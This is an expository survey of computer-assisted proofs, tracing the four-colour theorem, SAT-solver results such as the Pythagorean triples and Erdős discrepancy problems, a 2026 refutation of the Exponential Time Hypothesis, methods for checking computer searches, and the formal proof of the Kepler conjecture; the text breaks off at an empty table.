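After Heawood, mathematicians had to replace the vertex with five neighbours by larger configurations. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that one of them, now known as the Birkhoff diamond, is reducible. It consists of four vertices, each with five neighbours, that form two triangles sharing an edge. A ring of six vertices surrounds it. The ring has 31 colourings, not counting those that differ only by renaming the colours. Sixteen of them extend to the diamond directly, and Kempe swaps turn each of the other 15 into one that does.

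A program can do the same for any configuration. The one in Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time Coloring*, closely follows a program from the 1990s. It first marks the ring colourings that extend directly to the configuration. In each later round it marks a colouring if, however the chains outside the ring connect the ring's vertices, some swap turns it into one already marked. The rounds continue until every colouring is marked, in which case the configuration is "D-reducible", or until a round marks nothing new, in which case it is not.

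Infinitely many graphs could lie outside the ring, but the program has to check only the possible ways in which chains could join the ring's vertices. There are finitely many of these, and some are ruled out because a red–green chain can never cross a blue–yellow one.

A configuration that fails this test may still be "C-reducible". To test for this, one replaces the configuration with something smaller, for instance by merging some of its vertices, and colours the resulting graph. The smaller piece rules out some colourings of the ring, so the swaps need to work only for the remaining colourings.

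### Moving charge to prove a set unavoidable

The standard method for proving that a set is unavoidable is discharging, which the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch developed and Haken named. It treats the score 6 − d as an electrical charge on each vertex and moves charge between neighbours by fixed rules. The total charge remains 12, so some vertex must end up with positive charge. The rules must ensure that this can happen only near a configuration on the list.

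A theorem that Paul Wernicke proved in 1904 is a small example. It says that if every vertex of a triangulation has at least five neighbours, as in any smallest counterexample, then some vertex with five neighbours is adjacent to a vertex with five or six. To prove this by discharging, assume that there is no such pair and let each vertex with five neighbours give one fifth of a unit of charge to each of its neighbours.

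| Neighbours | Charge at the start | Most it can receive | Charge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | 0 (it gives away 1) | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | 3/5 | at most −2/5 |
| 8 | −2 | 4/5 | at most −6/5 |

A vertex with seven neighbours receives a charge of at most three fifths. Its consecutive neighbours are joined by an edge, and two vertices with five neighbours are never adjacent here, so at most three of the seven can give it charge. Vertices with more neighbours start further below zero and stay negative. No vertex ends with positive charge, but the charges must add up to 12, which is a contradiction.

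Wernicke's set is unavoidable, but nobody could show that its two configurations are reducible. A proof of the four-colour theorem needed an unavoidable set of reducible configurations, which required many more configurations and far more complicated rules.

### Heesch's computer runs

Heesch believed that such a set existed and that its configurations would be fairly small but very numerous. Haken, then a student, heard him lecture on this in Kiel in 1948 and remembered him mentioning some ten thousand cases, of which 500 had been checked at about one a day.

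In the 1960s Karl Dürre, a mathematics graduate who had become a schoolteacher, wrote a program for testing D-reducibility. By November 1965 he had used it on a CDC 1604A computer in Hanover to confirm that the Birkhoff diamond is D-reducible. The work grew quickly with the size of the ring. A ring of 10 vertices has 2,461 essentially different colourings, a ring of 14 has 199,291, and a ring of 18 has more than 16 million. In Hanover a ring of 12 typically took six hours and a ring of 13 took between 16 and 61 hours. Heesch and Dürre estimated that all ten thousand cases might need 50,000 hours. They later got access to a much faster CDC 6600 at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where they could also test rings of 14. They confirmed that more than a thousand configurations were D-reducible.

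In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computing centre at Brookhaven, argued that the four-colour theorem would follow if a single configuration with a ring of 14, later known as the horseshoe, was D-reducible. Heesch recognised it as one on his list of D-reducible configurations, and for a few days the theorem seemed to be proved. Shimamoto had the configuration tested again, and a 26-hour computer run showed that it was not D-reducible. His proof therefore failed, but the result did not cast doubt on the theorem, because a configuration can fail the test without producing a map that needs five colours.

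### What Appel, Haken and the computer did

Most people working on the problem collected reducible configurations and hoped to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Haken preferred to construct the unavoidable set first and test its members for reducibility afterwards. Heesch had noticed three features that no known reducible configuration had, so Haken looked for an unavoidable set whose members had none of them. He and Appel proved in *The existence of unavoidable sets of geographically good configurations* (1976) that there is a finite unavoidable set whose members have neither of the first two features.

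Appel and Haken had to keep the rings of vertices around their configurations small, because each extra vertex multiplied the computing time by about four. An earlier scheme by Heesch led to about 8,900 configurations, with rings of up to 18 vertices. They estimated that a thousand configurations of the largest size could occupy a fast computer for eleven years.

From 1972 Appel and Haken used a program to try out discharging rules, changing the rules or the program every couple of weeks. Late in 1975 they found that the rules worked better if charge could jump across vertices with six neighbours, which have no charge themselves. Adding this would have meant rewriting the program, so they carried out the final discharging procedure by hand. If a configuration did not prove reducible within 90 minutes on one IBM machine, or 30 on a faster one, they gave up on it and adjusted the rules to use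 others.

The final procedure had 487 rules. Appel, Haken and Haken's daughter Dorothea worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged vertices by hand to prove the set unavoidable. Computers took about 1,200 hours to test some 2,000 configurations for reducibility, using programs that Appel developed with John Koch, a graduate student. The computers never coloured or examined a whole map in these tests, and people did all of the argument covering infinitely many maps.

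Sources give different figures for the number of configurations. According to Wilson, the preprint of July 1976 listed 1,936, but some were duplicates and others were unnecessary because they contained a smaller configuration on the list. The version published in 1977 therefore had 1,482, and Appel and Haken later reduced this to 1,405. The abstract of the published reducibility paper, reproduced in Celebratio Mathematica, confirms that no ring is larger than 14.

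Cook, in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, gives 1,834 configurations. That number would fit a list from which only some of the unnecessary configurations had been removed, but Wilson records no such stage. The discrepancy doesn't affect the theorem, because a sufficient list stays sufficient when more reducible configurations are added. The shortest list was also not the quickest to check, and Appel saw no point in replacing twelve configurations that took five minutes with one that took two hours.

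### The 1997 proof

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas began to read Appel and Haken's proof in 1993 but soon gave up. They would have had to enter some 1,400 graphs into a computer by hand. They were more worried about the part written for human readers because, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. They decided it would be easier, and more fun, to make up their own proof using the same general approach.

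The work took Robertson, Sanders and colleagues a year. Their proof, published as *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997), uses only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. Under these rules, any vertex that ends up with positive charge has a reducible configuration among its neighbours and their neighbours, as Heesch had conjectured. Appel and Haken had to look further from the vertex, where a configuration could wrap around and meet itself, which caused many of the complications in their proof.

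Testing reducibility still required a computer, though even a ring of 14 now usually took less than a minute. The proof of unavoidability was written so that a person could check it in a few months or a computer in a few minutes. (Georges Gonthier later based his formal proof of the theorem on this version.)

The new proof also gave a faster way of finding a four-colouring. For a map of n countries, the number of steps grows in proportion to n², compared with n⁴ for Appel and Haken's method. In Wilson's example, which ignores constant factors, a computer doing a million calculations per second would colour a map of 1,000 countries in one second with the newer method and in more than eleven days with the older one.

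### Removing many configurations at once

The 1997 method finds one reducible configuration, removes it, colours the rest and puts the configuration back. Each removal can take about n steps and shrinks the graph by only a few vertices, so the total grows like n². In 2015 Ken-ichi Kawarabayashi and Mikkel Thorup started looking for a way to remove many configurations together, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*. They published a proof in March 2026 with Yuta Inoue, Atsuyuki Miyashita, Bojan Mohar and Carsten Thomassen.

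The earlier proofs guarantee only one configuration, because they locate it where the charge is positive. In a triangulation with a million vertices, it is possible for just 12 to have five neighbours and all the others six. The positive charge is then confined to a few places, and the rest of the triangulation is "flat", with zero charge.

Inoue and colleagues proved that large flat areas contain reducible configurations too. Suppose that a triangulation has no short loops that would allow it to be split and coloured in parts. If every vertex within 12 steps of a given vertex has zero charge after discharging, there is a reducible configuration within 14 steps of that vertex. So the number of configurations or short loops that can be removed without touching one another grows in proportion to n. The main structural advance is showing that reducible configurations occur almost everywhere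 in a large planar graph, not only where positive charge collects. Large flat areas also occur in suitable graphs on other surfaces, such as a torus, and the team is now trying to prove colouring theorems there.

The proof uses 8,202 configurations, all D-reducible. It builds on Steinberger (2009), *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, which proved the four-colour theorem without C-reducible configurations. C-reducibility would not work here because it controls only the initial colouring of a ring, and when many configurations are missing at once, swaps made for one can recolour the ring around another. A D-reducible configuration can still be filled in afterwards, whatever colouring its ring ends up with.

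| Proof | Configurations | Discharging rules | Largest ring | Growth in colouring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1977 | 1,482 | 487 | 14 | n⁴ |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | 32 | 14 | n² |
| Steinberger, 2009 | 2,822 | 42 | 16 | not its aim |
| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | 8,202 | 43, plus mirror images | 18 | n log n |

To colour a graph with n vertices, the new algorithm removes a fixed fraction of them, colours what remains by the same method and then restores the missing configurations. It chooses swaps across the whole graph that bring many rings closer to a usable colouring at once. About log n rounds of swaps are enough, each taking about n steps. For a million vertices, n² is a trillion, while n log n is about 20 million, using base-2 logarithms. These figures show how the work grows, not the actual running time, because they leave out the constant factor.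 That factor is enormous in the worst-case bound, since the proof guarantees only that a swap improves at least one in 786,432 of the remaining rings. On 30 October 2026 the same team removed the logarithm in *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time*. No algorithm can improve on that growth rate, because writing down the colours takes n steps.

Computers had a larger part in this proof than in the earlier ones. The flat case involves more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, which the program had to handle in groups. The team also used the program to build the list of configurations. Whenever it found a neighbourhood that contained none of the listed configurations, the team looked for a new configuration to add, and they stopped when it found no more such neighbourhoods. The final checks take a couple of hours on a computer with 256 cores. People designed the grouping and proved that these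 checks are enough, but nobody has to look at the 8,202 configurations.

Inoue and colleagues note that every correct proof so far has used a computer. Thomassen told Quanta that he would never stop thinking about how to prove the theorem without one. The present approach is unlikely to produce such a proof. In the 1960s Edward F. Moore constructed a map that contains no reducible configuration with a ring of 11 or fewer, so every unavoidable set of reducible configurations must include one with a ring of at least 12. A ring of 12 has 22,144 colourings. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working full-time would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of their harder configurations by hand.

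## Searching with SAT solvers

The Lehmers, Dürre and Lam's group each wrote search programs for a single problem, and most of that code could not be reused for the next one. Mathematicians can now often avoid this work by translating a question into a formula of true-or-false variables and giving it to a SAT solver, which handles a formula about Latin squares the same way as one about a computer chip.

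In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that a fast method for all such formulas would give fast methods for a huge range of other search problems. Most computer scientists concluded that no such method exists, and many doubted that solvers would ever be practical. But engineers kept improving them, and by 2019, according to Bright and colleagues, hardware and software designers were using them every day. Most solvers still build on a procedure that Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published in 1960.

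### The five-number puzzle as a formula

A solver reads a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. The puzzle of colouring the numbers 1 to 5 red and blue, so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour, involves six sums, and each sum gives two clauses.

| Sum | Not all blue | Not all red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 or 2 is red | 1 or 2 is blue |
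| 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 or 4 is red | 2 or 4 is blue |
| 1 + 2 = 3 | 1, 2 or 3 is red | 1, 2 or 3 is blue |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | 1, 3 or 4 is red | 1, 3 or 4 is blue |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | 1, 4 or 5 is red | 1, 4 or 5 is blue |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 2, 3 or 5 is red | 2, 3 or 5 is blue |

When only one alternative in a clause is still possible, it must be true. Unit propagation applies this rule until nothing more follows. Suppose the solver guesses that 1 is red. The clause "1 or 2 is blue" then makes 2 blue, and "2 or 4 is red" makes 4 red. Since 1 and 4 are red, 3 and 5 must be blue. But then 2, 3 and 5 are all blue, which violates the clause "2, 3 or 5 is red".

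A violation like this is called a conflict. This one came from the guess that 1 is red, so the solver adds the clause "1 is blue" to the formula and propagates again. Now 2 must be red, 4 must be blue, and 3 and 5 must be red, which violates "2, 3 or 5 is blue". There is no guess left to undo, so the formula has no solution.

### Learning from conflicts

In a large problem, a solver may have made hundreds of guesses before it meets a conflict, and most of them may have nothing to do with it. Graham's question about splitting the whole numbers into two parts, with no a² + b² = c² inside either part, gives a good example. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, point out that

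5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

If 5,180 and 5,865 are red while 625 and 7,800 are blue, there is no colour left for 7,825. A solver that meets this conflict can trace it back to those four numbers and add a clause requiring 5,180 or 5,865 to be blue, or 625 or 7,800 to be red. The solver will then avoid that combination whatever colours the other numbers have. Plain backtracking would only undo the latest guess, and could run into the same conflict many times.

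A clause found in this way is called a learned clause. After adding one, the solver can jump back over all the guesses that played no part in the conflict. It also restarts occasionally, dropping all its guesses but keeping the learned clauses, and then begins with variables from recent conflicts.

### What the solver produces when there is no solution

If a formula has a solution, anyone can check it against the clauses. If it has none, the solver can print a certificate, which lists its learned clauses in order and ends with an empty clause. An empty clause has no alternatives, so it cannot be true. For the five-number puzzle, the certificate has two lines, "1 is blue" and the empty clause.

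A separate program checks each line by assuming it is false and applying unit propagation. Assuming that 1 is red leads to a conflict, as above, so the first line follows from the formula. The checker adds that line to the formula, propagates again, finds another conflict and accepts the empty clause. It never has to guess, so it can be much simpler than the solver. If a bug made the solver skip part of the search, some line of the certificate would fail the check.

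Symmetry breaking requires a more permissive rule. Heule and colleagues assumed that 2,520 is red, choosing that number because it belongs to the most triples. The assumption does not follow from the formula, since swapping the colours in a good colouring where 2,520 is red gives another where it is blue. Their certificate format, DRAT, allows a clause that removes some solutions, as long as a test based on unit propagation guarantees that at least one remains if there were any.

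### The Erdős discrepancy problem

In the 1930s Paul Erdős conjectured that no infinite sequence of +1s and −1s has a finite discrepancy. The discrepancy is the largest total, ignoring the sign, that can be reached by adding up the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, for any step d and any stopping point.

For discrepancy 1, a person can do the unit propagation by hand. Suppose the first term is +1. The second must be −1, because otherwise the first two would sum to 2. The fourth must be +1, because the second and fourth must cancel, and the third must then be −1, so that the first four sum to 0. Continuing in this way forces −1, +1, −1 and −1 in positions 3, 6, 9 and 12, which sum to −2. Starting with −1 fails in the same way, so no sequence of 12 terms has discrepancy 1.

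Discrepancy 2 was much harder. The Polymath project's own program had stalled at 1,124 terms, and contributors to the project's wiki thought it "unlikely that we could answer this question just by a clever search". Konev and Lisitsa answered the question with an existing solver in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture* (2014). Their certificate was 13 gigabytes, which they compared to the size of Wikipedia.

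They shortened the certificate in *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties* (2014), using an encoding that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had pointed them towards. The new formula for 1,161 terms has 11,847 variables. About a tenth of these represent the terms, and the rest keep running counts of the +1s. On an ordinary PC, one solver found a sequence of 1,160 terms in about seven minutes, and another took about 13 minutes to show that 1,161 is impossible. The new certificate was 1.67 gigabytes, and checking it took about as long as producing it. Solvers delete learned clauses that are no longer useful, and this certificate recorded the deletions. Without those records it shrank to 850 megabytes, but the checker needed five and a half hours because it could not discard any clauses.

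For discrepancy 3, Konev and Lisitsa found the exact maximum length, 127,645 terms, only for multiplicative sequences, in which the term in position mn is the product of the terms in positions m and n whenever m and n have no common factor. Without that restriction, they found a sequence of 130,000 terms, and their solvers could not get much further.

In 2015 Terence Tao proved the conjecture for every finite discrepancy. He combined Polymath's reduction of the problem to a kind of random multiplicative sequence with a theorem about multiplicative functions that he had recently proved. His proof does not use the SAT result. It shows that sequences of discrepancy 2 cannot go on forever, but it does not show that the longest has 1,160 terms, which is still known only from the search.

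### Splitting a problem into a million parts

Graham's question was too hard for a single run of a solver. The formula for the numbers 1 to 7,825 has 6,494 variables, one for each number that belongs to a Pythagorean triple. Heule and colleagues first reduced it to 3,745 variables by repeatedly removing any triple with a number that belongs to no other triple. The search can ignore such a triple because one can colour that number last and choose whichever colour avoids a clash.

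They then used cube-and-conquer. A look-ahead solver tries both colours for a number and measures how much unit propagation simplifies the formula in each case. It splits the problem in two at a number that simplifies the formula a lot whichever colour it has. Repeating this gave a million subproblems, each defined by a cube, which is a list of 12 to 49 guesses. A second round of splitting divided these into billions of smaller subproblems, which a conflict-learning solver worked through.

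Splitting the problem took 21,900 hours of processor time, more than the 13,200 hours spent solving the subproblems. On five subproblems chosen at random, the conflict-learning solver working alone took between 1.1 and 6 times as long as the two methods together. The rule for choosing where to split made a bigger difference. Heule and colleagues estimated a total of about 300,000 hours with the standard settings, which they cut to 35,000 by tuning the settings by hand for this problem, so even a general-purpose solver needed expert adjustment. Because the subproblems are independent, 800 processor cores could finish the work in about two days.

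The full certificate contains a proof for each cube and a proof that the cubes cover every case. It took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 after compression. Heule and colleagues therefore published 68 gigabytes of cubes, from which anyone can regenerate the certificate in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check it in another 16,000. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes repeating the search and checking the proof with a program that had itself been formally proved correct. The search took 508 days of processor time, and the check took 2,608.

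All these checks assume that the formula correctly expresses Graham's question. The program that generates the formula has only 19 lines, so a person can confirm this by reading the code.

The search also showed why 7,825 is the limit. If 2,520 is red, every good colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 makes 5,180 and 5,865 red and 625 and 7,800 blue, which leaves no colour for 7,825. That last step is easy to follow, but it took a computer to show that the colours of those four numbers, and of 2,300 others, are forced.

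### Schur numbers, cubes and hexagons

Heule used the same approach in 2017 for the five-colour version of the sum puzzle. Leonard Baumert and Solomon Golomb had used a computer in 1965 to find that four colours work up to 44. In 1994 Geoffrey Exoo found a good five-colour colouring of the numbers up to 160, and Heule's search showed that no such colouring reaches 161. The certificate is two petabytes, ten times the size of the one for Graham's question. Bright and colleagues estimated that checking it would take about 36 years on one processor.

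Later results needed more human preparation. In 1930 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if equal cubes fill a space of any dimension without gaps or overlaps, two of them must share a complete face. By 2002 mathematicians had proved this for up to six dimensions and disproved it for eight or more, leaving only dimension seven. There are infinitely many ways to fill space with cubes, but earlier work had shown that a counterexample in seven dimensions exists exactly when one of a few finite graphs contains 128 vertices that are all joined to one another. Joshua Brakensiek, Heule, John Mackey and David Narváez used a solver to show that none of the graphs does. The search took 40 computers about half an hour and produced a certificate of about 200 gigabytes.

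In 2024 Heule and Manfred Scheucher proved that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside it. A set of 29 points without such a hexagon was already known, so 30 is the smallest number that guarantees one. A solver cannot try every position of the points, so the formula has a variable for every three points that records whether they run clockwise or anticlockwise, together with clauses that every real set of points satisfies. Some combinations of orientations satisfy these clauses but match no real set of points. The proof is still valid, because if every combination that satisfies the clauses contains an empty hexagon, so does every real set of points. The search took about 17,300 hours of processor time.

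The most recent results of this kind include Bright, Keita and Stevens's 2026 work on triples of 10 × 10 Latin squares. As with Keller's conjecture, a theorem first narrowed the question to patterns that the solver could search.

Solvers do badly when a problem depends on mathematics that is hard to express in clauses. To search for Williamson's matrices, Bright and colleagues connected a solver to a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas and performs exact calculations. Each matrix has to pass a test involving sums of waves, which almost all random candidates fail. When a matrix proposed by the solver failed, the algebra system sent back a clause excluding it. Solvers alone had covered the even sizes up to 30, and the combined system extended the search to 70, in a search space 25 orders of magnitude larger. It found matrices at every even size.

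### A defence of brute force

Heule and Kullmann defend such proofs in *The Science of Brute Force*. They argue that a solver does far more than list possibilities. The shortened formula for Graham's question allows 2³⁷⁴⁵ colourings, a number with more than 1,100 digits, and learned clauses eliminate nearly all of them in groups. Heule and Kullmann also argue that for questions of safety and security, such as whether a program can fail, a trustworthy answer matters more than understanding the reason for it.

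Their boldest suggestion is that some statements may have no short proof. Dean and Naibo describe them as conjecturing that the theorem about Pythagorean triples is an "alien truth", which people can understand but can prove only by a search too large for anyone to read. Heule and colleagues had gone further in 2016, conjecturing that a limit like 7,825 exists for any number of colours. They thought it conceivable that each case has only gigantic proofs, which grow so fast as colours are added that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove the general statement.

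Nobody has shown that the triples theorem lacks a short proof, and the discrepancy problem is a reason not to assume that it does. In 2014 the only known proof that sequences of discrepancy 2 must end was a file of several gigabytes. A year later Tao found a proof that people could read. The exact values 1,160 and 7,825 may still be alien truths, with no short proof, but it would be rash to infer this from a computer having proved them first.

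### Are these methods limited to simple statements?

Dean and Naibo object less to the proofs than to what people conclude from them. They argue that brute-force methods, including SAT solvers, can decide only statements of low logical complexity, which depends on how a statement combines "there is" and "for every". The theorem about Pythagorean triples is of the simplest kind, since it says there is an n for which a finite check of the colourings of 1 to n finds no good one. Goldbach's conjecture is a "for every" statement, and the logician Georg Kreisel showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to one of the same form. The Collatz conjecture combines the two, since it says that for every starting number there is a number of steps after which the sequence reaches 1.

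The discrepancy problem fits their account well. Erdős's conjecture is equivalent to the claim that for every bound there is a length at which all sequences exceed it. A solver can work on only one bound at a time, and this one proved the case for a bound of 2 but could not settle 3. Tao's theorem was needed to prove the claim for every bound.

The form of a statement is a less reliable guide to whether a solver can settle it once people begin to work on it. The four-colour theorem is about every map and the hexagon theorem is about every set of 30 points, yet mathematicians proved that each could be reduced to a finite check. Dean and Naibo note that once a statement has a proof, it is trivially equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4, so its complexity depends on which equivalences people already know. It is therefore safer to say that a solver can settle only finite questions, and that which problems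 can be reduced to such questions depends on the theorems available.

Dean and Naibo also drew a broader conclusion, which has held up less well. In 2024 they knew of no famous open problem that computing technology could be credited with solving, and they suspected that this might still be a long way off. About two years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on Dean and Naibo's list of harder problems. This counts against treating the limits of SAT solvers as limits on automated mathematics in general, though it doesn't contradict what they wrote about SAT solvers, since nobody proved the hypothesis by checking zeros one after another. Dean and Naibo had mentioned a way around those limits, which is to search for a proof of the statement. A proof is a finite object, so "there is a proof of this statement" is always of the simplest kind, however complex the statement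 is. But they expected such searches to face considerable difficulties with harder statements.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three alternatives, as in the formulas for the five-number puzzle and for Graham's question. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps in the worst case. By August 2026 the best algorithm needed about 1.307ⁿ, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page in an online list of open problems. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, better algorithms cannot bring the base arbitrarily close to 1.

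Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, observe that every known approach, including backtracking and local search, improves less on brute force as the clauses get longer. Some researchers had therefore conjectured that no method could do substantially better.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which is what 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means. The algorithm also works for longer clauses of any fixed length, so the limit that Vyas and Williams described applied to the known methods, not to the problem itself. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model and formalised in the proof assistant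 Lean. That algorithm also counts a formula's solutions.

In theory, exhaustive search is much further from the best possible method than most experts had believed. Many results showing that other problems cannot be solved quickly assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and they have now lost that support. The new running time is still far from polynomial (growing like a fixed power of n), so whether P equals NP remains open.

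None of this makes a practical solver faster. Taken literally, with natural logarithms and no constant factors, Aaronson's formula falls below 1.307ⁿ only when n exceeds about 1.1 million, and by then both numbers have more than 100,000 digits. The actual threshold is far higher. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the Boolean formula it is given has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search on any formula that a computer could store.

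According to lecture notes from MIT, practical SAT solvers often solve formulas very efficiently, but some practical formulas still force them into exponential time. For conflict-learning solvers, part of this limit has been proved without relying on any unproved hypothesis. In 1985 Armin Haken, a son of Wolfgang Haken, studied formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing, which is obviously impossible. He proved that if each step only combines two clauses into a new one, as in the example with 7,825, the length of the shortest refutation grows exponentially with n. Conflict-learning solvers derive their clauses by such steps, so they need exponential time on these formulas unless they also use another form of reasoning.

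## How computer searches are checked for errors

A result that depends on a computer search can be wrong for at least five reasons. A certificate protects against bugs in the solver but not against a mistake in the formula.

- The human reduction is wrong. The theorem that turns the question into a finite list of checks has a gap in its proof, or the list lacks a case.
- The encoding is wrong. The formula or data given to the program does not describe the intended problem.
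- The program has a bug and skips or misjudges a case.
- The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, translates it incorrectly.
- The hardware fails, for example when a bit in memory flips.

Encoding mistakes are easy to make. The two-colour sum puzzle has a solution for the numbers 1 to 4, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. If someone enters the sum 1 + 1 = 4 instead of 1 + 3 = 4, the formula requires 1, 2 and 4 to have three different colours, so a solver will report that there is no solution. The solver's certificate will pass every check, because the mistyped formula has no solution.

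### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | Reduction | Encoding | Program | Compiler | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the program again | No | No | No | Only with another compiler | Random faults |
| A second program by other people | Not if they share the reduction | If they write their own | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Internal consistency counts | No | Rarely | Often | Often | Often |
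| Certificates | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal proof of the whole argument | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |

Rerunning a program is the weakest of these checks. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that rerunning cannot detect programmer error, the most common cause of what people call computer error. It is useful against random faults, such as the two or three that Lam expected in the search for a projective plane of order 10.

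A second program is more informative, especially if it is written by people who have not seen the first. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, as happened when programs gave different counts of starting configurations for the plane. Agreement does not rule out an error, because both programs may depend on the same faulty theorem.

Counting the cases a search rules out can reveal a skipped branch. In the five-number puzzle, the colourings ruled out at the six dead ends had to add up to 16, and skipping a branch would have made the total smaller. But the count can't reveal that a program has wrongly rejected a good colouring, because that colouring is still counted as ruled out.

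A certificate makes it unnecessary to trust the search program, its compiler or the machine it ran on. The checker also needs a compiler and a machine, but anyone can write another checker. The theorems used to derive the formula still need separate proofs. *Finite projective planes of order 10* (Ludwig, 2023) is a discussion among users of the proof assistant Lean. Certificates for the search had been available since 2020, but nobody in the discussion could point to a complete formal proof that the plane does not exist.

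### Errors in the 1976 four-colour proof

The best-known mistakes in Appel and Haken's proof were in the part they did by hand. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student at RWTH Aachen, checked about 40% of the argument that their set of configurations is unavoidable and found an error in the discharging procedure. Rumours spread that the whole proof had failed. Appel and Haken answered them in a 1986 article, "The four color proof suffices", and published a corrected version of the proof as a book in 1989.

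Mistakes of this kind can often be fixed. If the authors have overlooked a neighbourhood of a positively charged vertex, they can look for a reducible configuration in it and add that to the list. Changing a discharging rule takes more work because it affects other neighbourhoods too.

In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier describes the errors found in the hand analysis of Appel and Haken's proof as small. He credits their 1989 book and the 1997 proof by Robertson and colleagues with removing most doubts about the theorem. But the 1997 proof still combined a written argument with programs that readers could not easily check by reading them.

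### Gonthier's formal proof

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, began in 2000 with only part of the code from the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem, to test how well the proof assistant Coq could handle a real program. He proved that the code met its specification, but the only way to establish whether the specification was right was to formalise the whole theorem, which he finished in 2005.

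Testing one configuration with a ring of 14 involves about 20 million cases, far too many to write out as logical steps. Gonthier instead wrote the reducibility test as a program inside Coq and proved that whenever the program returns "true" for a configuration, that configuration is reducible. Coq then ran the program on all 633 configurations. Computer scientists call this method computational reflection.

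The heavy computation took a few months of part-time work, but the graph theory took a few years, because mathematicians usually rely on pictures for steps such as cutting a map along a loop and gluing the pieces back together. Gonthier replaced the pictures with hypermaps, finite sets of points with three rules for moving from one point to the next. A hypermap is planar if its numbers of points, edges, nodes and faces satisfy a version of Euler's formula, which a program can check by counting.

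The finished proof has about 60,000 lines. It covers reducibility, unavoidability and the first step, which converts regions of the plane with arbitrarily complicated borders into a finite structure. Most papers on the theorem treat that step informally, and Gonthier had planned to do the same until he saw that his existing methods could handle it.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that combined a long written argument with three large computations.

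A packing contains infinitely many balls, so the proof first divides space into cells fitted to the packing. This reduces the conjecture to a claim about one ball and its close neighbours. The arrangement of the neighbours determines a planar graph, with a vertex for each ball and edges between certain nearby pairs. Any counterexample would produce a graph that satisfies a long list of conditions. Hales called such graphs tame. An exhaustive search listed all the tame graphs, and the list in the original proof had more than 5,000 entries.

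Hales and Ferguson then had to show that no real arrangement of balls produces any of these graphs. The distances and angles in such an arrangement satisfy complicated inequalities, which they replaced with simpler linear ones. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the idea with the conditions x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. If y replaces x², and we keep only the fact that y ≥ 4, then x + y ≥ 6, which contradicts x + y ≤ 3. Discarding information never removes a solution, so if the linear system has no solution, neither does the original.

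The third computation proved about a thousand nonlinear inequalities by interval arithmetic. This method stores each number as a range certain to contain it, such as 3.14 to 3.15 for π, so rounding cannot produce a false result. Hales and Ferguson wrote separate programs for this part and compared the results.

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to check the proof of the Kepler conjecture. They worked for years until they were exhausted and quit, according to Hales's *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024). They had checked many individual claims and found them essentially correct, and reported a "strong degree of conviction" that the approach was sound, but they could not certify the whole proof. They put their confidence at 99 percent, according to Nautilus' *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* (2026).

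The *Annals* published a shortened version of the proof in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006. *Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018) quotes the review in *Mathematical Reviews*: "Nobody has managed to check all the details of the proof so far". The reviewer added that most mathematicians nevertheless assumed the proof was correct.

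### Flyspeck

In January 2003, Hales had announced a different way to settle the matter. In the Flyspeck project, he and his collaborators set out to write a formal proof that covered both the text and the computations. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work. They finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years, with about half a million lines of proof scripts. They formalised the written part and the linear programs in the proof assistant HOL Light, and the list of tame graphs in Isabelle.

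| Part | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
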